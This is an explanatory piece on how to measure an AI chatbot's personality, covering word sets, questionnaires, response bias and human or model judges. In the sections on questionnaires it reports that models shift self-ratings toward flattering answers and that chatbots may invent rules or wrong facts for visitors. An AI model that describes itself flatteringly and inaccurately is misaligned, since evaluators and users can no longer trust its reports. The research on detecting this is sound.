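In 1967, the psychologist Dean Peabody found a way to use evaluative words without confusing praise with description. He chose words in sets of four, so that each way of behaving had both a flattering and an unflattering name. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, illustrate the method with "cautious", "timid", "bold" and "rash". Suppose the library's readers give its chatbot these average ratings:

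| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | cautious 4.5 | timid 2.5 |
| Goes ahead | bold 3.5 | rash 1.5 |

The descriptive contrast compares the rows:

(4.5 + 2.5 − 3.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 1.0

The evaluative contrast compares the columns:

(4.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 2.0

Each contrast is a difference between two averages and can range from −4 to +4, so these ratings show more approval than caution. An ordinary scale would not show this. If the form had only "cautious" and a reverse-keyed "rash", the chatbot would score 4.5 out of 5 and look extremely cautious. If it had only "timid" and a reverse-keyed "bold", the chatbot would score 2.5, slightly below the middle. The readers' opinions are the same in both cases, but their approval raises the first score and lowers the second.

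Now suppose a second group of readers likes the chatbot less and rates it 3.5 for "cautious", 3.5 for "timid", 2.5 for "bold" and 2.5 for "rash". Their descriptive contrast is also 1.0, but their evaluative contrast is 0. The two groups agree about how cautious the chatbot is and differ only in how much they approve of it. A habit of agreeing with everything would not affect either contrast, because it would add the same amount to all four ratings and cancel out.

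Attitude cancels out of the descriptive contrast only if the two rows are equally flattering overall. In Leising and colleagues' equation, attitude adds aA to each rating, where a is the word's attitude weight and A is how much the reader likes the chatbot. If the weights are .25 for the flattering words and −.25 for the unflattering ones, the attitude terms cancel. If "rash" is a worse insult than "timid", with a weight of −.40, the descriptive contrast gains (.25 − .25 − .25 + .40) / 2 = .075 for each point of liking. A reader who likes the chatbot very much (A = 2) would then make it look .15 more cautious than it is. This error is small, and ratings of tone can help find words that reduce it.

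The evaluative contrast can reflect real character as well as halo. A chatbot that declines to guess at a medical diagnosis but gives a straight answer about an embarrassing book request may deserve both "cautious" and "bold" and neither of the unfavourable words in the set. Saucier and colleagues acknowledge that removing desirability from ratings also removes real information, which tends to make the ratings worse at predicting other things. But they also report that people's self-ratings agree better with their peers' ratings on non-evaluative scales than on ordinary ones. They suggest measuring description separately and adding a broad evaluative scale when evaluation matters. Peabody's sets can supply both scores. *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, for instance, uses "thrifty", "stingy", "generous" and "extravagant" to measure how favourably people see leaders without asking them directly.

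A more serious limitation is that many traits have no such set. Peabody left out the words for achievement and affiliation in 1967 because he couldn't separate their description from their evaluation, and he only returned to them in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984). This is a problem for a library that wants to measure warmth. Honesty can be partly covered. "Candid", "tactless", "tactful" and "evasive" would make a plausible set for how bluntly the chatbot speaks, but English has no favorable word for giving visitors wrong information, such as incorrect opening hours.

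### Words for people and words for assistants

All these methods assume that the list contains the right words, but Völkel and colleagues found that a single way of collecting words can easily miss some. Their survey, interviews and online reviews yielded 626 different adjectives. Of these, 493 came from only one source and 28 came from all three. The reviews supplied words such as "laggy" and "clunky", which a psychologist would not put in a list for describing humans.

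Some of these words appeared in a factor the researchers called Artificial, one of ten in the final ratings. It included "synthetic", "robotic", "monotonous" and "intrusive". It was only weakly related to the other nine factors, with correlations between −.09 and .25, so a form without such words would not have measured it. Words that belong to agreeableness in humans were spread over several factors, including Approachable, Social-Inclined and Social-Assisting, so being easy to approach and being willing to help may be distinct qualities in an assistant.

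The ten factors are less convincing as a general description of assistants. They explained 49% of the variation in the ratings, and 86 of the 349 words did not clearly belong to any of them. A bigger concern is that each person rated only one of three assistants, so most of the differences between ratings must have come from the people and their experiences. The words may therefore have grouped together partly because some users were more satisfied than others. For example, the Confrontational factor included "abusive", "deceitful", "messy" and "clunky", which have little in common except that an annoyed user might choose any of them. It also correlated .64 with the Unstable factor. Völkel and colleagues noticed that most of their factors were plainly desirable or undesirable and recommended studying the words' connotations separately.

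Human trait words partly fit AI assistants. A better test of them would use at least several dozen personas, with several people rating each, so that differences between the personas can show up in the factors.

### Five dimensions in a model's probabilities

Another study seems to suggest the opposite. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, found dimensions resembling the human Big Five without giving a model a questionnaire. They showed a language model each of 208 personal stories, followed by a question asking for one adjective to describe the author's personality. They then calculated how likely the model was to answer with each of 100 adjectives that Goldberg had selected as markers of the Big Five.

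They recorded these likelihoods as logarithms. For one Llama model, the averages ranged from −5.7 for "introverted" (about 1 in 300) to −20.0 for "unenvious" (about 1 in 500 million). Much of that gap reflects how common the words are, so Suh and colleagues centred the scores and analysed how each word's likelihood varied from story to story. They used singular value decomposition, which is closely related to factor analysis, to reduce the 100 columns of scores to a few underlying dimensions. The first five accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and they matched these to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

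The dimensions match their named traits only roughly. The word with the largest positive loading on the "extraversion" dimension was "careless". None of the ten words at the positive end of the "openness" dimension described openness. They included "anxious", "withdrawn" and "cold", while "creative", "energetic" and "daring" were at the other end. Still, a story's position on each dimension correctly predicted its author's matching trait in 73% to 90% of cases, so the probabilities clearly carry information about the text.

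GPT-4 wrote all of the stories after a prompt assigned it one of the 32 possible combinations of high and low Big Five traits. The five differences were therefore in the material from the start, and finding them again shows mainly that GPT-4 can express these traits in writing and that another model can detect them. The model being tested described the stories' fictional authors rather than its own persona.

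The choice of words also made this result more likely. A list of Big Five markers can't produce an "artificial" dimension, because it has no words for one. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, considered the selection of words by far the most important influence on which factors emerge. This result may therefore differ from that of the voice assistant study partly because the two studies used different word lists.

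Older evidence also suggests that such dimensions can come from language alone. In *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, Peabody (1987) took 57 pairs of opposites, such as "warm" and "cold", and had four judges rate how similar in meaning each of the 114 words was to each pair. Although the judges didn't rate any people, their ratings produced factors that resembled the Big Five, plus one for values such as honesty and fairness. Peabody and Goldberg compared these factors with those from ratings of people and found an average similarity of about .75, on an index where 1 is a perfect match. Two sets of ratings of people were no more similar to each other.

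A language model has learned from text that "kind" and "considerate" mean nearly the same thing, so its probabilities for the two words should rise and fall together whatever it reads. This would happen even if the model had no consistent character. To learn about personas, researchers would have to replace the stories with conversations from many personas that were not built from Big Five prompts, then check the resulting dimensions against how those personas behave.

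### An adjective or an act

The library could ask raters about conduct instead of looking for better adjectives. "Tells visitors when it doesn't know the answer" is a narrower item than "honest" and requires less interpretation. Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, arrange the language for describing people in four levels: verbs for a specific action ("type"), verbs that interpret an action ("help"), verbs for a state of mind ("like") and adjectives ("friendly"). Each level is harder to check against a transcript than the one before it.

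Adjectives are convenient because they summarise so much. A 1981 paper, *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions*, defines "Mary is gregarious" as a claim that over some period she will do gregarious things often, compared with the norm for such acts. The acts may look nothing alike, and some belong to the category more clearly than others. When raters call a chatbot "warm", one may be thinking of its exclamation marks and another of its patience with a confused visitor. They may also have different norms in mind, because a reply that is warm for a chatbot might be cool for a librarian. The rating doesn't show the researcher which acts or which norm a rater used, and it can easily reflect how much the rater likes the chatbot instead.

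Statements of conduct reduce this problem but require more work. Because each covers so little, they are likely to correlate less with one another, so a scale needs more of them to be equally reliable. If statements of conduct correlate only .1 on average, it takes 38 of them to match the alpha of ten adjectives that correlate .3. Many will also describe situations that never came up in the conversations a rater saw. A list written for a library chatbot may be useless for a tutoring chatbot, although raters can score both on "patient".

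Narrow wording doesn't remove evaluation either. "Insults people" describes conduct but is still damning, which is why some questionnaires make respondents choose between equally desirable statements. Specific items also don't guarantee accurate answers when a model rates itself, as Contreras found with items about behaviour typical of language models.

The choice of words should depend on how the library will use the score. "Warm" is a good item for learning whether visitors feel welcome. If the library is deciding whether to let the chatbot answer questions about fines, it needs to know how often the chatbot invents a rule. A statement about the chatbot's conduct is better for this than an adjective, and a librarian can check it against the rulebook.

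## Giving the model a personality questionnaire

Having a chatbot rate itself is much quicker than reading transcripts to check its conduct against a rulebook, and even a 300-item questionnaire costs little to run. But the answers depend on how the researcher asks the questions, and a chatbot can produce a neat personality profile for reasons that have little to do with its character.

### Running the questionnaire

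The usual prompt gives the model a statement, explains the scale and asks for a single number. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) told models to guess if they were unsure, and discarded a whole run if one answer in it was unusable. This excluded at most 0.35% of the runs in any experiment.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and his co-authors calculated how likely the model was to continue the prompt with each option on the scale, and took the most likely option as its answer. The model writes nothing, so it can't refuse, and every item gets a number, even "I am the life of the party", which hardly applies to a library chatbot. A librarian might do better to let the chatbot decline items and report which ones it declined. If it declines mostly unflattering items, such as "Insult people", leaving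 them out of the average makes the scale less balanced.

The researcher also has to decide whether to put each statement in a new chat or ask them all in one session. In one session, the model can see its earlier answers, so the order of the questions can affect the results. When Tosato and colleagues compared the two, the four models with at least 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave steadier answers in one session, while the nineteen smaller models became much less steady. But a model's answers may be steadier simply because it is matching what it said before.

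Tosato and colleagues measured the effect of question order by testing 25 openly available models on the same 71 items in 250 random orders. The items came from the Big Five Inventory and a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so any differences came from the order. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale.

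That matters less for a trait score than for a single answer. The Big Five Inventory has about nine items per trait, and averaging nine independent deviations of .3 would leave a deviation of .1. Answers from one session are probably not independent, so the true deviation is likely higher. Still, reordering the items left most trait scores unchanged in the study of simulated users.

Rewording the items made answers more variable for the four largest models, though not significantly for the smaller ones. Adapting the items to chatbots, for instance by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not help either. Letting models reason before they answered mostly made their answers more variable, possibly because they produced a different justification each time. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. That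 is a strong conclusion to draw from questionnaires, and they acknowledge that self-reports may not capture how a model behaves.

Asking the same question many times is useful only if something can change between the answers. With the randomness setting at zero and a new chat each time, thirty repetitions should give practically the same answer. Researchers therefore raise the randomness setting or vary the prompt. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* treats the resulting variation as part of the model's personality and describes each trait by a mean and a variance. Reporting both is sensible, but the variance also depends on how much the researchers changed the randomness setting or the prompt, so it means little unless they report that too.

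An average can hide a pattern among the answers. Two personas can both average 4 on extraversion, one by always answering 4 and the other by alternating between 3 and 5. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o play American and Chinese-American personas and fill in a 50-item questionnaire, then compared analyses based on average scores with those based on correlations among the answers. Randomizing the question order reduced performance by 21% for the average-based analysis and 42% for the correlation-based one. When the questionnaires shared an order, the correlation-based analysis recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the average-based one.

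The pattern therefore seems to contain information about a persona that the averages lose, but patterns are only comparable between questionnaires that use the same order. This evidence comes from one model and two kinds of persona, so it may not generalise. For now, it seems reasonable to average trait scores over several orders and to keep the order fixed when comparing patterns.

### The case for questionnaires

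The best evidence for questionnaires comes from the Cambridge group, who put 18 models through the checks psychologists apply to a new test. Their preprint appeared in 2023 and the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in 2025. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, this is the first scientifically validated test framework of its kind.

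Cronbach's alpha and correlations require many respondents, and a model is only one, so the group took 50 short biographies, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", from an existing dialogue dataset. They combined these with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the scale to make 1,250 prompts, each of which served as a respondent. With each prompt, the model answered 419 items: the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 shorter tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each model gave 523,750 answers in total.

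Models that had training in following instructions did far better than "base" models, which had only learned to continue text. For the instruction-trained Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high .90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67. (A negative alpha means that items meant to go together mostly moved in opposite directions.)

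The table shows some of the validity results. The middle column is the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. The last column shows how far this exceeded the average absolute correlation between different traits. The group wanted a difference of at least .40.

| Model | Same trait | Difference from other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | −.24 |
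| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |

Scores on the main questionnaire also correlated with scores on the 11 shorter tests much as they do in people. In the largest Flan-PaLM, for example, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement. But the same model also answered the shorter tests, and a model trained on a huge amount of human writing should be able to reproduce the link between conscientiousness and valuing achievement. The Cambridge group suspect that the abilities behind reading comprehension also help models imitate personality. These correlations don't show whether the answers predict what a model does.

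The Cambridge results also come from different prompts given to one model, so they don't show that a questionnaire can tell two unprompted models apart. In Contreras's study of unprompted models, scores on the new scales correlated at most .53 with scores on the Big Five Inventory, and no correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. A close match was unlikely because the new scales cover traits specific to language models, but .53 is still far below .90.

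### Leaning toward one end of the scale

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested whether questionnaires reveal real differences between unprompted models. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 46 open models and ten commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They presented each item in a new chat, with randomness set to zero, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people who answered the same 300 items.

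They wanted to separate traits from directional response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, whatever the item says. Their equation for a single answer is:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the scale's midpoint and θ is the respondent's level on the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is positive for respondents who lean toward high numbers and negative for those who lean toward low ones, and ε is noise. A higher θ raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a higher b raises both.

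On a scale from 1 to 5, m is 3. Averaged over enough items to cancel the noise, the forward answers come to F = θ + b and the reverse-keyed answers, before any recoding, to R = 6 − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

θ = 3 + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose the library's chatbot averages 4.0 on forward items such as "Make people feel at ease" and 3.6 on reverse-keyed items such as "Insult people". Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) / 2 = 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, and its bias toward high ratings is (4.0 + 3.6) / 2 − 3 = 0.8. A questionnaire with only forward items would give it 4.0 and make it look warm, while one with only reverse-keyed items would give it 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and make it look rather cold.

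Ordinary scoring of a balanced questionnaire gives the same 3.2, because it averages 4.0 and 2.4. Balanced keying keeps the bias out of the score even if nobody calculates the bias. But many questionnaires are only partly balanced. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, (1 − 2p) × b remains in the score. *semanticfa* (2026) counts 18 reverse-keyed items in a common 50-item Big Five questionnaire, or 36%. A scale with that share would give the library's chatbot a score of 3.2 + .28 × 0.8 = 3.4.

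The same reasoning applies to a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages should have low reverse averages, and the two should correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation should be positive. Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs for people and models on every trait:

| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, models | Forward–reverse correlation, people |
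|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

Under the equation, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the systematic differences between respondents, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, that is (1 + .68) / 2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82) / 2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of these differences in models and 9–16% in people.

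Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stayed between .55 and .74 without those models. Some reverse-keyed items contain a "not", which models might misread, but leaving these items out changed almost nothing.

Bias can also make a poor scale look reliable, much as attitude does with flattering words. Meyer and colleagues added 24 tests of risk-taking. Some involved choices between gambles, where a model might be biased toward, for example, whichever option is labeled B. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, models' answers to different items correlated .61 on average, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced tests, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha fell as low as −.52.

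Across all 29 tests, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the consistency of models' answers, compared with −.41 for people. The relationship held across ten ways of asking the questions, including one long session instead of new chats and a reversed order of options. Someone who sees an alpha of .9 for a chatbot's self-report should therefore check how many items were reverse-keyed before taking it as a good sign.

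The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the share of each answer, so it also depends on how similar the models' traits are. If the models' trait levels have a standard deviation of .2 and their biases one of .4, bias accounts for .16 / (.16 + .04) = 80% of the variance, even though neither spread is large. Models whose developers all aim for the same helpful assistant may well have similar traits.

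Most of the 56 models are also smaller than the ones a library would probably use. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as an individual person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the difference was not significant. Ten commercial models are too few for firm conclusions, so the result is a strong reason to distrust rankings of small open models but a weaker one for the leading chatbots.

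Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier profiles, including the Cambridge group's. However, bias is unlikely to explain the Cambridge group's high reliability, because the IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced and bias lowers alpha on a balanced scale. An alpha above .90 therefore suggests that the biographies moved forward and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions, as a trait should. A good model can apparently answer coherently as a persona described to it, but the differences between unprompted models still mostly reflect how they use the scale.

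The bias is fairly stable within each model, but its cause is unclear. It can't simply be a habit of agreeing, because some models lean toward low numbers. To correct it, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half of the items, so that 1 sometimes means "strongly agree". This would be easy to do, but nobody has tested it yet. Reversing the scale for all of the items doesn't help.

### When every answer is flattering

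Balanced keying can't detect a model that always gives the desirable answer. Such a model answers 5 to "Make people feel at ease" and 1 to "Insult people". The formulas give it a trait level of 3 + (5 − 1) / 2 = 5 and a bias of (5 + 1) / 2 − 3 = 0, the same as for a truly warm chatbot. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Meyer and colleagues' equation counts it as part of the trait level, so their estimates of bias don't include it.

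In Tosato and colleagues' study, larger models scored higher on self-reported agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower on neuroticism, manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Some of their scores were outside the usual human range. The more favorable scores may reflect better training, or just a greater ability to produce answers that sound good.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can distort their answers and tested a questionnaire that makes this harder. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 personas. For each persona, they drew random levels of the Big Five traits, correlated as they are in people, and turned them into a description made of adjectives, such as "You are very…". Each model answered once after being told to be honest and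 once after being told to make a really good impression.

The models rated 60 statements from 1 to 7. They also completed a graded forced-choice version, in which they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and marked which one described them better and by how much. Each pair combined two almost equally flattering statements about different traits, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", so choosing one over the other did little to make a persona look better.

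To match the pairs, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate every statement's desirability 30 times. The statements in a pair differed by at most .18 on a nine-point scale. When the two models rated 100 trait words from Britz and colleagues' list, each model's ratings correlated .95 with people's, so the matching should hold roughly for human readers too. But both models also took the questionnaire, and the pairs may be less evenly matched by other models' ratings.

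Pairs need a special scoring method because if each choice earned a point for one trait, another trait would lose that point, and every persona would end up with the same total. Okada and colleagues instead used a model in the tradition of Louis Thurstone, which gives each statement an appeal equal to the persona's trait level multiplied by a weight. For example, a persona might have a level of 1 on agreeableness and −.5 on neuroticism. If "Respect others", on the left, has a weight of .8 and "Remain calm under pressure", on the right, has a weight of −.8, their appeals are .8 and .4. The right-hand appeal minus the left-hand one, divided by √2, is −.28, so the persona should lean toward "Respect others". The scoring method finds the trait levels and weights that best fit all the choices together.

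The researchers measured faking as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. If scores rise by .6 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of .5, the effect is 1.2. With ordinary ratings, every model's scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits, and the effects were consistently large. With matched pairs, the overall effect shrank for every model, typically to .5 or less, although some models' scores still shifted noticeably.

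Under the honest instruction, however, scores from pairs often matched the assigned personas less closely than scores from ordinary ratings did. For most models, the scores from pairs still correlated at least .50 with the assigned traits. The comparison somewhat favored the ordinary ratings, because they provided 60 answers and the pairs only 30.

The study shows that matched pairs reduce the effect of telling a model to look good. It can't show whether an ordinary chatbot's "honest" answers are already too flattering, because there is no assigned profile to compare them with. The 50 personas did have assigned profiles, but the prompt described each profile to the model, so answers that match it partly repeat the prompt.

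Okada and colleagues took the correlations between their personas' traits from a meta-analysis of human data. These correlations average about .31, ignoring sign. Based on the Cambridge table, the correlations between different traits were higher, at about .42 in GPT-4o and .56 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A general tendency to give more or less flattering answers could explain the higher correlations, but so might the biographies.

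A library could not easily build this kind of test on its own. Okada and colleagues estimated the weights from hundreds of completed questionnaires, far more than one chatbot would provide. If the library reused their pairs, it should show each pair twice, swapping the sides the second time, because a preference for the right-hand option would be another directional bias.

### What a self-rating tracks

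Personality questionnaires ask what a model is generally like. Researchers also ask a model how it feels at a particular moment, and can then compare its answer with its internal activity. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) did this for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It used probes, which score how closely a model's internal activity resembles its activity when told to act, for example, happy rather than sad.

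Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked it to rate its current state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores during the reply. Even where the relationship was clearly positive, the probe scores explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings on average. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell.

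The ratings were more closely related to the probe scores taken as the model began to answer the question. In the cases with a clear relationship, those scores explained 13.6% of the variation. By then, the question had changed the model's internal activity. The probe scores were typically about three standard deviations away from their values at the start of the reply to the user's next real message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far.

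Artificially shifting the activity along a probe's direction usually shifted the rating the same way, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they were not specific either, since a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings of the four states also tended to rise and fall together, although the probe scores before the question did not, which looks a lot like a halo effect. A model's rating of its own state was almost as closely related to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant".

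Larger models in the study were no better at reporting the state they were in before the question, but none were close to the size of today's leading systems. The probes may also detect the emotional tone of the text rather than anything like a feeling. Asking the question is less likely to distort the answers on a trait questionnaire, because "I am warm" describes a general tendency rather than a momentary state. But a library that wanted to know how patient its chatbot had been in each conversation would learn more by having someone read the conversation than by asking the chatbot afterward.

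## Having people or other models rate the persona

Having people read the library's conversations costs more than giving the chatbot a questionnaire, and it brings back the halo effect. But people judge what the chatbot wrote to visitors rather than what it claims about itself. Another language model can do the same reading very cheaply, provided its scores agree with people's. With either kind of rater, the results depend heavily on choices the library makes before the reading starts.

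### Setting up the ratings

If staff pick the conversations they remember, the ratings will describe unusual visits. A random sample from the logs will describe ordinary visits, but it can miss the cases that matter most. If 2% of conversations are disputes about fines, a random sample of 40 will contain about one. A library that cares about these disputes should draw extra ones and report their ratings separately. Repeating the same questions adds texts but not situations, so a chatbot that answers 20 questions ten times each produces 200 texts but covers only 20 situations.

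Raters shouldn't know which model or prompt they are judging. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders and then rated how accurately its replies reflected the traits they had selected. Such ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether users feel in control, but a poor way to find out what the chatbot is like, because people who have just moved a slider expect to see a change.

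Names can also influence LLM judges. For one experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote 90 research proposals to make different models' styles more alike. Ten judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10, first without labels and then with labels that attributed them to the judge itself or to another model. The label changed the overall score by an estimated 0.196 points. The true source had no detectable effect (0.011), although the rewriting may have removed traces that would let a judge recognise its own work.

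The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so subtracting a constant from every score would not correct for it. The effect was small, at 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and was measured on research proposals rather than personas, but hiding the name takes almost no effort. Chatbots often introduce themselves, so the library should also delete names inside the transcripts.

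Raters need to know what the scores mean. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give their judge three anchors for coherence: 0 for text that isn't valid English, 50 for a confused, rambling answer and 100 for one that clearly understood the question. An anchor can still be ambiguous. They reserve 100 for answers with no hallucinations but also say a completely incorrect answer can score 100, so the judge has no clear rule for scoring a fluent answer with an invented fact.

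For "patient", the library could define a rating of 1 as scolding a visitor who repeats a question, 3 as giving the same answer again, and 5 as finding a clearer way to explain it. A "can't tell" option would cover conversations where nobody tested the chatbot's patience.

The library must also decide whether raters judge one trait at a time or all of them together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments for its main results, following earlier work that recommends them to protect against halo. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) supports this recommendation with an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a summary four scores in one output. The later the researchers placed the coherence score, the less it agreed with experts' ratings. A language model generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones, so the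 first score can bias the others toward it.

A model judge should score each trait in a new chat, and people can rate all forty conversations for patience before they start on honesty. This makes it harder to copy one score from another, but it doesn't remove the halo effect, because a charming conversation can still raise the score for every trait. It also helps to ask readers, after they have rated the traits, how much they liked the chatbot. Without that answer, nobody can work out how much their liking affected the scores.

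Finally, every target needs several raters, preferably the same ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of how 12 models score essays, differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and their differing reactions to particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. If each chatbot has its own judge, a severe judge makes its chatbot look worse. Having the same four judges rate every chatbot removes this effect from the comparison, and averaging their ratings cuts the variance from their differing reactions to a quarter, which would be 3.6% using the figures from the essay study.

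Averaging over several readers makes human ratings more reliable in the same way, but it doesn't remove any liking the readers share.

### Five hundred chatbots with one user each

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, compared chatbots' questionnaire scores with users' impressions of them. They drew ten random sets of five adjectives for the high end of each Big Five trait and ten for the low end, and put "extremely" before each adjective. They combined each of the resulting 100 descriptions with each of five tasks, such as planning a trip or comforting someone in distress, to make 500 chatbots, all running on GPT-4o.

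Each of 500 participants completed a task with one chatbot and then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire. The chatbots answered the same questionnaire and two longer ones about themselves. The chatbots' scores on the three questionnaires agreed closely with one another, with correlations of about .85, but much less with the participants' ratings.

The middle column of the table below shows how much higher users rated the chatbots set high on a trait than those set low, averaged over the five tasks. The last column shows the correlation between the chatbots' self-reports and the users' ratings.

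| Trait | High minus low setting, users' ratings (1–5 scale) | Correlation of self-reports with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.42 | .58 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | .33 |
| Extraversion | 0.73 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.59 | .24 |
| Openness | 0.47 | .23 |

Self-reports matched users' impressions best on agreeableness, the only trait on which the adjectives changed those impressions much. In the social support task, users gave the chatbots with high and low conscientiousness almost the same average rating (3.93 and 3.97), and the correlation with self-reports was −.03. A chatbot consoling someone about a failed exam has little chance to show whether it is organised. The weak correlations may therefore mean that some chatbots reported traits they would not show in any task, or that this task gave them no chance to show them.

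The design also lowers the correlations. Each description set only one trait, so 400 of the 500 chatbots had no instruction about extraversion. Each chatbot also had only one user, so an odd reaction could not be averaged out with other users' ratings. If a single user's rating had a reliability of .4, which is a guess, the highest possible correlation would be √.4 = .63, and the observed .20 for extraversion would become .20 / .63 = .32, which is still weak. Zou and colleagues have good reason to doubt that a questionnaire can replace users' ratings, but their exact figures apply to one model and one way of writing prompts.

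Their results on user experience need more caution. In the travel task, users' ratings of interaction quality correlated .71 with their ratings of the chatbot's agreeableness and .76 with their ratings of its conscientiousness. No correlation between the chatbots' self-reports and user experience exceeded .17 in either direction in any task. The researchers conclude that perceived personality predicts interaction quality and self-reported personality doesn't.

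However, the same user rated both the personality and the experience, one right after the other. Someone pleased with a travel plan may also rate the chatbot as organised and kind, and this halo effect could produce much of the .71 and .76. It could not affect the self-report results in this way, because the chatbots didn't rate the experience. A fairer test would have one person use the chatbot and rate the experience, and another read the transcript and rate the personality.

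Contreras found an even weaker relation (.09) for models without assigned personalities. Together, the two studies suggest that users learn most from a questionnaire when the chatbot's prompt gives it a strong, visible trait. In that case, they might learn as much by reading the prompt.

*Robots with Attitudes* (2025) shows how people's impression of one trait can affect their ratings of others. In a preliminary study, people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a non-agreeable chatbot and rated it on a short Big Five questionnaire. The agreeable chatbot scored 5.00 for agreeableness and the other 2.38. But the agreeable chatbot also scored higher for conscientiousness (5.50 against 4.33) and emotional stability (5.39 against 3.33), and readers thought it was more intelligent. Assuming groups of equal size, the differences are about 2.2 standard deviations for agreeableness, 1.4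 for emotional stability, 0.9 for conscientiousness and 0.5 for intelligence.

This looks like a halo effect, but the unfriendly replies may really have seemed less calm or less careful. A study could rule out that explanation, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with their filmed instructor. A friendly and an unfriendly chatbot would give the same correct answer to a question about opening hours, and readers would rate how accurate it was. If they rated the friendly chatbot's answer as more accurate, its tone must have influenced them.

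### How a trait judge produces a score

Much of the recent work with trait judges comes from research on steering, in which researchers add a direction associated with a trait (a persona vector) to a model's internal activity and check whether its replies change. This produces too many replies for people to rate, so another model judges them. The judge's prompt contains a definition of the trait, a question, the steered model's reply, and an instruction to consider only that trait. The judge then gives a score from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word "REFUSAL" if the model declined to answer.

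Izawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six traits, including "sycophantic", "humorous" and "passionate". Each score is an average of the numbers the judge might write, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the one number it does write. To calculate it, they take the judge's 20 most likely next words or numbers and keep only the whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the judge gives 70 a probability of .5, 80 a probability of .3 and 60 a probability of .2, the score is .5 × 70 + .3 × 80 + .2 × 60 = 71.

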